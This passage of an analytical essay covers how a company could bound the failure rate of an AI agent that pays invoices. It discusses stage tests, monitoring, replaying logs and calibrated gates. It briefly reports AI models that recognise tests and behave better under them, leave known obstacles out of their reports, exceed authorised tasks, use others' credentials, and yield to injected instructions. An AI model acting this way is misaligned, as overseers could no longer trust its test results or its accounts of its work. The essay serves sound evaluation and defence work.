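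As long as the risk is small, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the risk if the agent always restarts, but multiplies it by up to 16 if the agent keeps all its progress.

The company's tolerance of one database failure in a hundred years is a 1% chance per year. If the software stops every run after ten actions, the agent makes at most 500,000 attempts a year. At 95% confidence, the formulas require the following number of clean tests:

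| What the agent keeps after a failed attempt | Clean tests per stage | Clean tests in total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63 | 252 |
| Its progress, until the invoice is finished | 135 | 540 |
| All its progress, even between invoices | About 455,000 | About 1.8 million |

The middle row shows the most realistic goal. An agent can often retry a step within the same invoice, but the company can close its session, delete its notes and withdraw its editing rights before the next one. These resets reduce the number of tests needed by a factor of more than 3,000.

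#### The assumption behind the bound

Replacing 15 million runs with 540 stage tests requires the strong assumption that the agent's chance of passing a stage in live use never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and state that the tests do not check it.

The invoice agent may well behave differently when a tester places it in a situation than when it gets there on its own. If it has opened the database and selected every supplier without a tester's help, it has probably misunderstood its instructions, and the same misunderstanding makes it more likely to enter new bank details and confirm the warning. It doesn't have that misunderstanding when a tester sets up the situation, so it may well stop.

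A cause shared by all the stages can invalidate the bound. Suppose a faulty instruction file makes the agent pass every stage on 1% of days, and the agent passes none on other days. Testing each stage separately on random days would give a 1% chance of passing each one, and multiplying the four chances gives one in 100 million, but the true chance of passing all four on any given day is one in 100. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove the same point with a two-stage example. They also warn that the agent may improve between attempts or find a route that skips a stage, and they cite earlier evidence that stage-based estimates can be too low.

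If the stages can depend on each other in any way, splitting the task does not reduce the number of tests needed. The company could then conclude only that the whole failure is no more likely than its least likely stage, and it would need 15 million clean tests of that stage. The reduction in testing comes entirely from the transport assumption. Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs applies here too.

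### Choosing a method for the invoice agent

The company does not need these methods for the claim about wrong payments, because it can test that claim directly with 2,995 clean runs. The methods are only worth considering for failures like the corrupted database.

| Method | What the company needs | What it gets | Why the result may be too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Each test invoice's chance of causing the failure | An estimate for the riskiest invoice of the year | The test lacked a risky kind of invoice |
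| Importance sampling | The model's weights | An estimate for each tested invoice, and a lower bound | Some ways of failing stayed rare |
| Stage tests | A list of unavoidable stages, with a prepared situation for each | An upper bound for a year's work, if the transport assumption holds | The live agent passes stages more often than the tested one |

Stage tests suit the company best because they work with a rented model, they can handle runs of many actions, and the company controls the resets that make them practical. Extrapolation is hard to apply because it is difficult to calculate the probability that a run of ten actions, with replies from several databases in between, ends in a particular failure. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by measuring the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword.

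The company can make the transport assumption more plausible but cannot prove it. It can take the starting situations from logs of runs in which the agent began to go wrong by itself, rather than inventing them, and keep the full history of each run. It can also repeat the tests on different days and with different instruction files to look for shared causes.

If the company can run an open model itself, importance sampling is still useful for rejecting agents and finding faults. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the database failure would rule an agent out, since even the lower bound of 1 in 200,000 is 25 times the tolerated rate. Developers could also study the failed runs to see how the agent can corrupt the database, then block those routes. If the agent only needs to read suppliers' bank details, the company should remove its permission to change them, which would reduce the risk more than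 any of these tests.

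## Whether the bound still holds in live use and after changes

Suppose the invoice agent completes 2,995 test runs without a wrong payment, and the company puts it to work with a limit of one wrong payment per 1,000 invoices. The calculation is correct, but it applies to one version of the agent, tested on invoices like last year's. The limit can fail to hold in live use if runs start to affect each other, the invoices change, somebody attacks the agent, the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or the company changes the agent.

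### Dependence within a run and between runs

On a more basic level, the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard PAC ("probably approximately correct") theory does not apply directly to agents in the first place. The theory uses samples to derive bounds with a stated confidence. It assumes the observations are independent, but each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it.

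This objection is valid for counting actions, but not for counting runs. Whether a run fails depends on the invoice, the state of the company's records at the start, and the model's random choices. If the company draws all three afresh for each run, the outcomes are independent, however closely the ten actions within a run are linked. An early misreading that spoils all ten actions still counts as one failed run.

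Counting actions instead of runs can give a false bound. Suppose 0.5% of runs go wrong at every action and the rest have no errors, so that 0.5% of all actions are wrong. A test of 300 runs has a 22% chance of showing no failures. If the company then treated the 3,000 actions in those runs as independent, it would compute an upper bound of 0.1% per action, a fifth of the true rate. Counting the 300 runs gives a bound of 1%, which is above the true rate.

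Bensalem and colleagues also object that identical instructions can produce different plans. A sample of independent runs measures this ordinary randomness as long as the probabilities stay the same.

Bensalem and colleagues' other objections concern guarantees assembled from parts. In their design, a plan passes through three layers of checks. One compares the plan with the user's instructions and policies, another decides whether the system is certified for the current situation, and the last controls the actions as they happen. The researchers want to certify each layer separately and combine the results, but they warn that the uncertainty grows with every layer.

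If the invoice company splits the 5% error among three layers and finds no failures in 2,995 tests of each, the bound is about 1.37 per 1,000 for each layer and 4.1 per 1,000 for all three. If it instead tests 2,995 whole runs and finds no failures, the bound is 1 per 1,000. Separate certificates help to locate a fault, but a company that can test the complete system should take its bound from whole-run tests.

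Layers that use the same language model may also fail together. Bensalem and colleagues regard this as making the bound too cautious. Their system is unsafe if any layer fails, so failures that coincide make fewer runs unsafe than independent failures would. With a back-up check, however, coinciding failures are dangerous, because a reviewing model that misreads the same invoices as the agent cannot catch the agent's errors.

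In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how far rule violations by two linked agents depart from independence. One agent worked on a computer task in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and then handed its workspace to a second copy with no memory of the first one's work. The share of runs in which both agents broke the sandbox's rules was four times the product of their separate rates, which is the share expected if their violations were independent.

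Shared memory can make an agent less reliable in live use than in tests that reset the memory. Suppose the invoice agent misreads a supplier's bank details once in 2,000 invoices, which is within the tolerance. If in live use it saves the wrong details and also sends the supplier's next five payments to the wrong account before anyone complains, its failure rate may be about six times higher, or 3 per 1,000.

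Resetting can also make an agent look worse than it is. When Zhao and colleagues tested the second agent from a clean workspace, it broke the rules in 17.8% of runs, compared with 11.5% in the actual relay. When it started from copies of the workspace saved at the handover, the rate was just under 12%. The invoice company can therefore either erase the agent's memory between invoices in live use as well as in the test, or start each test run from a randomly chosen copy of the live memory and records.

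#### Faults that come and go

A fault that is always present in the model is not a problem for the bound, because it affects the test runs as often as the live ones. A fault that comes and goes is harder to catch. Suppose the model's provider uses a faulty configuration on one day in 50, and on those days the agent gets 10% of payments wrong. Its average failure rate is 2 per 1,000, double the tolerance. Whether a test of 3,000 runs finds this out depends on how the company spreads them:

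| Test days, chosen at random | Runs per day | Chance that the agent passes with a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 98% |
| 30 | 100 | 55% |
| 150 | 20 | 7% |
| 250 | 12 | 3% |

If invoices failed independently at the same average rate, the chance would be 0.25%. A one-day test of 3,000 runs samples the provider's configuration only once. The same applies to a shared payment tool, a supplier database or an instruction file, any of which can be faulty for a while. In live use, such a fault shows up as a cluster of wrong payments on the same day or through the same tool. The company can guard against this by spreading the test over many days and making the agent stop for the day after a few confirmed errors.

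### Changed inputs

The invoice claim covers last year's mix of invoices, and the mix will not stay the same. A general formula limits the damage:

live failure probability ≤ tested failure probability + δ.

Here δ is the total variation distance between the two mixes, the largest difference in the probability they give to any group of invoices. The formula is safe, but a small change in the mix can raise the limit a lot. If one invoice in 1,000 is of a new kind, δ is 0.001, and the limit doubles to 2 per 1,000. The doubled limit is right if the agent gets every new invoice wrong, but far too pessimistic if it handles them like the others.

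Some tools try to detect such changes automatically. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) notes that an agent's behaviour can drift while it stays within its permissions, even if its code is unchanged. The paper cites a simulation of 847 workflows in which task success fell by 42%, with the decline typically starting after about 73 interactions. Marín and Chaudhary's software, RiskGate, compares the agent's recent tool calls and transaction outcomes with those from a reference period, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It raises an alarm when the difference is larger than chance would explain. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet measured how well RiskGate works.

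Even a perfect detector of this kind would measure only the size of a change, and a large change can add less risk than a small one. In the company's weighted test, the agent made 0.56 wrong payments per 1,000 invoices. If partial deliveries rose from 9% to 15% of invoices, replacing routine ones, the rate would rise to about 0.67. If instead one invoice in 1,000 came in a new format that the agent always misread, the rate would rise to about 1.56. The first change affects sixty times as many invoices and would set off the alarm much sooner, but it adds only about a tenth as much risk.

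A better defence is to check each invoice against the conditions in the claim before the agent starts. Software can easily recognise a new currency, a new country or a supplier with no history, and send those invoices to a clerk until the company has tested enough of them. The middle layer in Bensalem and colleagues' design does this. This check cannot catch changes that nobody thought to list, and a gate calibrated on past cases has the same weakness.

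Bensalem and colleagues would also like guarantees that weaken gradually, so that a small departure from the tested conditions loosens the bound a little instead of voiding it. This requires a way to measure how much two situations differ. Such measures exist for quantities like time and speed, but they know of none for the meaning of an instruction or a plan. The company can use the weighted calculation when the shares of the invoice kinds it knows change, but it has no basis for a small correction when it receives a kind it has never tested.

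### Attackers

The bound applies to the average failure probability over invoices that arrive in the ordinary course of business, but a fraudster can choose which invoices to send. If the agent fails on one invoice in a million, a fraudster who finds out which one can send it every day. Reweighting the test results does not help, because the mix of attacks depends on the agent. Marín and Chaudhary describe attackers who watch how a system responds, learn its limits and stay just inside them.

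Models differ widely in how well they resist instructions that an attacker might hide in an invoice or an email. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports tests in which the start-up Gray Swan used 15 attacks. The attacks had a 94.3% probability of compromising Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and a 2.3% probability of compromising Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model.

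Even 2.3% is 23 times the invoice tolerance, but the loss depends on how often someone attacks. If the rate applied to each attempt, one malicious invoice in every 1,000 would add 0.023 wrong payments per 1,000 invoices. At that rate, a fraudster who sent 1,000 malicious invoices in a week could expect about 23 to succeed, costing up to 115,000 dollars. The test data put no bound on how many a fraudster will send, and his attacks may be better than the testers' were.

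Developers can search for such weaknesses instead of waiting for an attacker. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that look for misbehaviour by changing a model's tasks and surroundings, then adapt their next attempt to its response. They have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. This kind of search finds faults worth fixing, but its tests are not a random sample, so finding nothing does not put an upper bound on the risk.

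To guard against attacks, the company therefore has to rely on limits that hold for every invoice. The cap of 5,000 dollars per invoice is one such limit, but it is not enough alone because a fraudster can send many invoices just below it. A daily limit on payments to new or recently changed accounts restricts the total, and confirming new bank details with the supplier by telephone blocks the most obvious fraud even if the agent fails to detect it.

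### Models that recognise tests

Unlike an ordinary payment program, a language model can sometimes behave differently because someone is testing it. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Anthropic's model remarked on being tested, or refused to answer for that reason, in about 13% of cases in one kind of test. According to Anthropic, the model generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model behaved worse in some cases, but still at least as well as its predecessors.

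Newer models appear to recognise tests more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes this finding and expects later versions to always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. The card also reports that both 6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. A company that relies on an agent's own account of a test run may therefore miss failures.

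A simple calculation shows how much recognition could matter. Suppose the agent recognises a share r of the test runs and behaves perfectly in those, but never behaves that way in live use. Only the other runs then provide evidence, and the upper bound from n clean runs becomes about

3 / [n × (1 − r)].

With r at 13%, the company's 2,995 clean runs support a limit of 1.15 per 1,000 instead of 1. With r at 90%, the limit is 10 per 1,000, and with r at 100% the runs support no limit. Nobody knows r for the invoice agent. Counting the runs in which it mentions a test gives only a minimum for r, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

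Recognizing a test does not always make a model look safer, however. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models' beliefs about what a test is about seem to explain part of the difference. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing them. That is not enough for an upper bound, because the company needs to know that the live failure rate is no higher than the tested one.

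OpenAI tries to make tests harder to recognise by giving models real conversations to continue while another model imitates the tools' replies, but inconsistent replies can still reveal the test. The invoice company has an easier job because it can give the agent real invoices as they arrive and connect it to the real databases, holding every payment request in a queue until a clerk has judged it. If live payments also go through a queue and the agent gets the same reply either way, it has no way to recognise the test. Three weeks of this would supply the 2,995 runs but would slightly delay payments to some suppliers.

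The queue removes the signs of a test, but the claim must still be limited to the conditions tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions in a September 2026 note that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Changes to the agent

The invoice claim lapses when the company changes the model, instructions, tools or permissions. This applies even to a new version of the same model, because newer versions are not always safer. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI cancelled a planned release because internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and inclined to go beyond its authorised tasks. Bensalem and colleagues accept that the probabilities in their design have to come from fresh runs after every change of model.

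Repeating the whole test after every small change would be wasteful, however, if the company already has a log of 50,000 live runs. AGENT-RISK is a method for finding out how much of the answer is already in the log. Its main example is an agent whose actions a second model, the monitor, scores for risk. The organisation wants to add a gate that steps in when the score is too high. For each logged run, the method works out what the gate would have done, up to the first action at which the new system would behave differently from the old one. Each run then falls into one of three groups:

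- **Unchanged:** The gate would never have stepped in, so the logged outcome stands.
- **Stopped:** The gate would have ended the run. Harm from before that point still counts, later harm does not, and the organisation decides how to value the unfinished task.
- **Unresolved:** The gate would have refused the action and let the agent carry on. The log cannot show what the agent would have done next.

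The harm rate after the change is the sum of the three groups' contributions. Without further evidence, the unresolved runs could all end well or all end in harm, which gives a lower and an upper limit. To narrow the range, the organisation restores a saved copy of the system from just before the refusal, applies the gate, and lets the agent continue.

#### The sandbox study

Zhao and colleagues tried this on an agent that carried out computer tasks in a sandbox, where harm meant breaking one of its rules. They logged 7,200 runs without a gate and considered two gates that refuse risky actions and let the agent continue. One would have refused an action in 14% of the runs, the other in 41%. They decided in advance to approve a gate only if the data showed, with 95% confidence for each limit, that the harm rate was at most 25% and the task success rate was at least 37%.

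| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, with reruns of the unresolved runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision with reruns, and in live runs | Reject | Approve |

The log settled neither decision, because both ranges extend to either side of 25%, but the reruns settled both correctly. Given the existing log, the reruns took half as many calls to the agent as the smallest live test that would have reached the same decisions. The researchers worked out the size of that test afterwards. The shortcut of treating every refusal as the end of the run would have put gate 1 at 24.5% and led to its approval.

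The invoice company could avoid many more test runs. Suppose it wants a gate that refuses suspicious payments and lets the agent correct them. From a year's log it concludes, with 97.5% confidence, that the gate would refuse a payment on at most 5% of invoices and that the runs without a refusal would produce at most 0.2 wrong payments per 1,000 invoices overall. The runs with a refusal may then add another 0.8 per 1,000, so up to 1.6% of them may end in a wrong payment. To show this with 97.5% confidence, the company needs to rerun 229 randomly chosen refusals without a single wrong payment. Together, the two results support the claim at 95% confidence, so the company doesn't need another 2,995 runs.

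The bound holds in live use only if the reruns behave like live runs. If the failure rate after a refusal could be one percentage point higher in live use than in the reruns, the reruns would have to show a rate of at most 0.6%, which takes 613 reruns without a failure. If the difference could be 1.6 points, no number of reruns would be enough. Zhao and colleagues prove this limit in general form. In their four comparisons of this kind, live harm was always higher than predicted, by less than one percentage point. A difference of that size hardly matters for a limit of 25%, but it could exceed the invoice company's entire tolerance of 0.1%.

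#### When replay does not work

Replaying logged runs reveals little about a changed agent if the change affects every run from the start. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the model, the new one reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so they could not use the log to assess it. The old model reproduced all of its runs when given the same inputs and random seeds. The invoice company should therefore treat a new model as a new agent and repeat the full test.

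Longer runs also make the harm rate harder to determine from the log. With a gate that lets the agent continue, the share of unchanged runs fell from 77% to 57% as the step limit rose, and at 40 steps the log was only enough to bound the harm rate between 4.3% and 47.3%. A gate that ends the run avoids this problem because nothing happens after the stop.

The method also assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent does not adjust its behaviour in anticipation. When Zhao and colleagues mentioned the gate in the agent's instructions, the gate ended 181 of 400 runs, more than predicted from the log. A company that tells its agent about a new check is also changing the agent's instructions, so it has to test both changes together. The evidence is limited to a sandbox and a simulated airline booking desk, with models from one family and agents that were not trying to evade oversight.

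#### What the log has to contain

To determine whether a gate would have prevented a harm, the log needs to include when the harm occurred in the run, not just the final outcome. If a gate would have stopped a run at its third action, and the log shows only that the agent altered a supplier's record at some point, the gate would have prevented the change if it happened at the fourth action but not if it happened at the second. Logging more runs in the same way would not resolve this.

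In a test on 300 runs, Zhao and colleagues could certify a harm rate of at most 6.4% for a gate that ends runs when the log recorded the harm at each step. Without that one field, the best limit they could certify was 15.9%. The invoice company would need to record the following before it knows which changes it will want to make:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Everything the old and new rules read at each action, including risk scores and any random seed | Working out what the new rule would have done |
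| The time of each harmful change and each cost | Telling whether a stop would have come early enough |
| The final outcome of each run | Scoring the unchanged runs |
| How the provider ran the model, such as whether it processed requests in batches | Knowing whether a rerun can reproduce the original |
| Copies of the records and the agent's context before risky actions | Restarting unresolved runs |

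The company does not need a copy for every action, because a gate with a fixed threshold first intervenes at an action whose risk score is higher than all earlier scores. If a run's scores are 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the company would only consider thresholds above 0.5, it needs one copy, from just before the third action. Zhao and colleagues also advise logging under the most permissive gate that is safe. The company can replay a stricter rule on that log, but a log made under a strict rule lacks the runs that a looser rule would have let continue.

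### Monitoring that stays valid however often it is checked

These precautions cannot rule out a change that the company has overlooked, so it should keep counting wrong payments after launch. If it ran a separate test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could be as high as 93%, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. Anytime-valid inference limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole period, however often the company checks.

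The idea is easiest to understand as a bet. The company starts with one dollar and bets, on each invoice, that the agent fails more often than 1 in 1,000. The odds are fair for an agent that fails exactly that often. One such bet, designed for a suspected rate of 3 in 1,000, changes the company's stake E as follows:

- After a correct payment, multiply E by 0.997/0.999, or about 0.998.
- After a wrong payment, multiply E by 0.003/0.001, or 3.

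This is the sequential test described earlier, except that the company now bets that the agent exceeds the tolerance. If the agent meets the tolerance, the stake E again has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If it does reach 20 dollars, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the agent has exceeded the tolerance. Statisticians call such a stake an e-process.

This method also deals with much of the dependence that worries Bensalem and colleagues. The invoices need not be independent, because the false-alarm limit holds as long as each invoice's chance of failure, given everything before it, is at most 1 in 1,000. If an error saved in the agent's memory raises that chance above 1 in 1,000, the agent has exceeded the tolerance and the alarm is correct. Bensalem and colleagues consider anytime-valid methods promising for renewing certificates during use, although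 the methods give wider intervals and nobody has yet extended them to designs with several layers.

The alarm sounds sooner when the agent's failure rate is higher. If the rate is 1 in 100 from launch, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 400 invoices, or three days. At 3 in 1,000, it takes about 2,600 invoices, or just under three weeks, by which time the agent has made about eight wrong payments. At 1.5 in 1,000, the stake will most likely shrink, and the alarm may never sound. The company could also bet some of its money on smaller increases, but these take longer to detect however it bets.

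A good record makes a later rise in failures harder to detect. After 25,000 invoices with five wrong payments, the stake has fallen to almost nothing. If the failure rate then rose to 3 in 1,000, the company would need about nine months to win the stake back. It can instead start a new bet every month, but it then has to raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 240 to keep the chance of a false alarm over the year at 5%. At that threshold, a failure rate of 1 in 100 still sets off the alarm in about a week, but a rate of 3 in 1,000 may not set it off within the month.

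The alarm is only as good as its information about failures. A payment to a fraudster may look correct for weeks, until the real supplier complains. OpenAI also acknowledges that its own monitors can miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. The invoice company could have a clerk check a random sample of payments in full, but checking 10% of them makes detection ten times slower. At a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, the alarm would then sound after about six months and 78 wrong payments, which could cost 390,000 dollars.

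Monitoring cannot restore the original bound, because it covers only invoices the agent has already handled, and extending its results to next month still requires assuming that nothing important changes. For a failure like the corrupted supplier database, a single event would set off an alarm, but only after the damage had occurred. For wrong payments, the company can decide how much it is willing to lose before the alarm sounds and choose the number of checks accordingly. If 3 in 1,000 payments were wrong, for example, the clerk would have to check about 40% of payments to keep the expected loss below 100,000 dollars.

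## Limiting risk by calibrating when the agent may act alone

A company whose agent fails too often can still use it by adding a gate that lets the agent pay some invoices alone and refers the rest to a clerk. This lowers the failure rate in the invoice claim, which does not count referrals as failures.

The simplest gate sends every invoice of one kind to a clerk. In the company's test of three kinds of invoice, the upper bound was 1.2 wrong payments per 1,000, slightly above the tolerance. If a clerk handles every invoice with recently changed bank details, about 500 a year, the agent can no longer get these wrong, and the bound from the same test falls to 0.98 per 1,000. The company may choose this rule after seeing the results because its separate limits for the three kinds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

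A rule like this helps only if the failures occur mainly in a kind of invoice that software can recognise. Suppose a cheaper agent gets 1% of payments wrong, and the errors are spread across all kinds of invoice. The company then needs a risk score for each payment and a threshold above which the gate refers the payment to a clerk. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing that threshold from labelled cases.

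### Choosing the threshold

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced the method. For the invoice agent it has four steps:

1. Give each payment the agent proposes a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more risk. The score might come from a second model, or from how often repeated runs disagree.
2. Collect n proposed payments that a clerk has labelled right or wrong. The developers must not have used these payments to build the score.
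3. For each possible threshold, count the wrong payments that score at or below it, since the gate would have let these through. Choose the loosest threshold for which

   (wrong payments let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

   where α is the highest rate the company will accept.
4. In live use, pay the invoices that score at or below the threshold and refer the others.

With 999 labelled payments and an α of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong payments, since (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%. At the company's tolerance of 1 in 1,000, it may let through none. With fewer than 999 labelled payments, this fraction exceeds 1 in 1,000 even if no wrong payment gets through, so the agent is not allowed to make any payment alone.

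The limit holds even if the score is bad, because a bad score only makes the gate refer more invoices. But it requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the labelled and live payments together would not change their joint probabilities.

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives a full proof, which we can illustrate with the 999 labelled payments and one new payment, with α at 1%. We set aside each of the 1,000 payments in turn and choose the threshold using the other 999. At that threshold, the gate lets through at most nine wrong payments among the 999, and so at most ten among all 1,000.

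The loosest threshold that lets through at most ten wrong payments among all 1,000 is at least as loose as any of the other thresholds. Any wrong payment that gets through when set aside must therefore be one of those ten or fewer. Under exchangeability, the new payment is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of being one of them is at most 1%. The "+ 1" in the formula allows for the possibility that the new payment is wrong.

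The argument also requires that loosening the threshold never reduces the harm. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the method can fail badly otherwise. If the harm at each threshold were decided by an independent coin toss, a company that tried enough thresholds would by luck find one with no harm in the labelled cases, but that threshold would be no safer than the rest. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to situations where loosening the threshold can reduce the measured harm. Its guarantee depends on how much the chosen threshold changes when the company leaves out one labelled case.

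### A limit on the average

The method needs only 999 labelled payments for a limit of 1 in 1,000, while the earlier test needed 2,995 clean runs, because the method's limit holds only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines this average over both the labelled cases and the next case. If many companies calibrated a gate this way, wrong payments would make up at most 1 in 1,000 of their invoices on average, but some of the companies' gates would be too loose.

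For the agent that gets 1% of payments wrong, calibrating on 999 labelled payments puts the threshold just below the lowest-scoring wrong one. The gate's true rate then exceeds 1 in 1,000 in 37% of calibrations, since 0.999^999 ≈ 0.37, and exceeds 3 in 1,000 in 5% of them. The company calibrates only once, so it would probably prefer a limit that holds with 95% confidence.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, describe such a version. It chooses the loosest threshold at which the Clopper–Pearson limit on harm is still below α. This allows fewer wrong payments among the labelled cases:

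| α | Labelled payments | Wrong payments let through, average guarantee | Wrong payments let through, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 999 | 9 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 0 | Agent may not act alone |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9 | 4 |

At 95% confidence, the minimum is again 2,995 labelled payments, so a gate does not reduce the testing needed for a given limit. However, it can allow an agent with a 1% failure rate, which would almost certainly fail the earlier test, to do part of the work.

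### CORA, a gate for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each action, a model called the Guardian scores the risk from the user's goal, the current screen, the recent history and the proposed action. If the score is above the threshold, a second model, the Diagnostician, examines the action and recommends that the agent ask the user, think again or stop. To resist hidden instructions, the system fixes the user's goal at the start and treats any text on the screen as untrusted evidence.

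With a limit of 5%, the gate let the agent execute 89.95% of 1,075 held-out actions, and 2.42% of the 1,075 were both harmful and executed, well within the limit. In another comparison at the same threshold, which tested the Diagnostician, the agent executed 93.30% of actions and the harm rose to 5.67%, above the limit. This is probably because the Diagnostician let some refused actions go ahead. The guarantee covers only actions that score below the threshold, so it also would not cover a wrong payment that the gate refers to a clerk and the clerk approves.

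Feng, Du and colleagues also built Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks. The harmful tasks cover 29 apps and are divided equally among harmful user requests, on-screen text meant to redirect the agent, and the agent's own mistakes. The researchers deliberately kept these tasks separate from the calibration data, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

On the harmful tasks, CORA's underlying model executed harmful actions in 4.37% of steps with CORA and 3.58% without a gate. CORA's reported advantage is a higher "goal achievement rate", 79.8% against 44.4% without the gate. However, the paper's appendix defines this rate as the share of steps executed, which does not show whether the agent finished the task. The published rates also do not quite fit their definitions, because for three of the eight systems, harmful executed steps make up a smaller share of executed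 steps than of all steps, which is impossible. The clearest evidence of usefulness is a test on 20 harmless tasks. The model completed eight with CORA and six without it, but the test is too small to show a real difference.

#### Harm as a share of what?

The CORA paper says that a user who sets α to 1% can expect at most 1% of the agent's autonomous actions to be harmful. But its formula limits harmful executed actions as a share of all *proposed* actions. If the gate lets the agent execute only half of its proposals, up to 2% of the executed actions may be harmful.

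The gap can be much wider. Suppose the invoice agent gets 1% of payments wrong and the gate's scores are random numbers. The gate can meet the limit of 1 in 1,000 by letting the agent pay 10% of invoices alone, because 1% of 10% is 0.1%. The agent then pays 5,000 invoices a year alone and gets 50 wrong. The gate has not made these payments any safer, and their error rate is still 1%, ten times α.

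The invoice claim counts wrong payments as a share of all invoices, including referrals, so the formula limits the risk the company wants to control. The limit of 50 wrong payments a year stays the same whether the agent pays 5,000 invoices alone or 49,000. But an auditor deciding how far to trust a payment the agent made alone needs to know what share of those payments are wrong. The company cannot put that share directly into the formula, because it may rise or fall as the threshold loosens.

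CORA limits harm per action, so if each invoice takes ten actions, the company would need a limit of 1 in 10,000 per action and at least 9,999 labelled actions. The company can avoid this by scoring only the proposed payment, since each invoice has just one.

### How many invoices the gate must refer

Before it calibrates anything, the company can work out the least number of referrals that any gate would need. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a floor for gates that limit the failure rate among executed cases. Let μ be the agent's failure rate without a gate, and let p be the share of cases it executes alone. The failures come from two groups:

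- Among the executed cases, at most a share α may fail, which contributes at most α × p.
- Among the referred cases, at worst all would have failed, which contributes at most 1 − p.

Together these give μ ≤ αp + (1 − p). Solving for the referred share gives

1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

If the invoice agent has a μ of 1% and the company wants an α of 0.1%, the gate must refer at least 0.009/0.999, or about 0.9%, of invoices. That is about 450 a year, even if the score ranks every wrong payment above every correct one. A better statistical method can't lower this minimum, but an agent that got only 0.2% of payments wrong would lower it to about 50 invoices a year.

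Real scores are imperfect, so the actual number of referrals can be far above the floor. To stay within 50 wrong payments a year, the agent with a 1% failure rate would need roughly the following:

| Score | Referrals a year | Clerk's time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 450 | 75 hours |
| Places 90% of wrong payments among the riskiest 5% | 2,500 | 417 hours |
| Random | 45,000 | 7,500 hours |

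These figures include no margin for the limited number of labelled cases. The gate's value depends mostly on the score. The agent's own confidence may not be good enough, since the most accurate agent on Princeton's tracker scored 0.54 for discrimination, where random ratings would score 0.5. Kotte found that a model's token probabilities were hardly better than random on most tasks. Agreement among ten answers to the same question was a better signal, scoring between 0.60 and 0.82. Using it for an invoice agent would take up to ten runs per invoice and would not reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time.

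#### Tests on 716 set-ups

Kotte also tested how often a gate can get a certificate. He combined six open models, eight datasets, up to six scores and several error limits between 5% and 20%, which gave 716 set-ups. The tasks included finding names in text, answering questions and extracting data into a fixed format. For each set-up, he looked for a threshold that would keep the error rate among released answers below the limit with 90% confidence.

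Between 51 and 80 of the 716 set-ups got a certificate, depending on the statistical bound, and none of these exceeded its limit on the test data. When Kotte repeated the exercise with five random splits of the data, about one in 300 to 400 certified set-ups exceeded its limit.

They were rare mainly because the models made so many mistakes. On average, the models got 46% of answers wrong when finding names and 62% when answering questions. At an error limit of 10%, the floor means the gate must withhold at least 40% of answers in the first task and 58% in the second. Data extraction, with an average error of 3%, was already below that limit and needed no referrals.

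The models came from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. They are far less capable than today's best models, so the share of set-ups that got a certificate is a poor guide to what a company could achieve now. The floor applies to any model because it follows from arithmetic.

The strictest limit in these tests was 5%, fifty times the invoice tolerance. At low limits, the number of cases needed depends heavily on the choice of statistical bound. To certify a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 90% confidence, Kotte's bound based on Hoeffding's inequality would need about 1.5 million error-free cases. His second bound, which accounts for how much the errors vary, would need about 7,000, and the Clopper–Pearson limit would need 2,302.

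### When the cases change

A calibrated gate depends on live cases resembling the labelled ones, just as a tested agent does. Kotte calibrated a gate on one dataset and used it on another for the same task, such as a different collection of general-knowledge questions. In 14 of 16 such transfers, the error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% limit.

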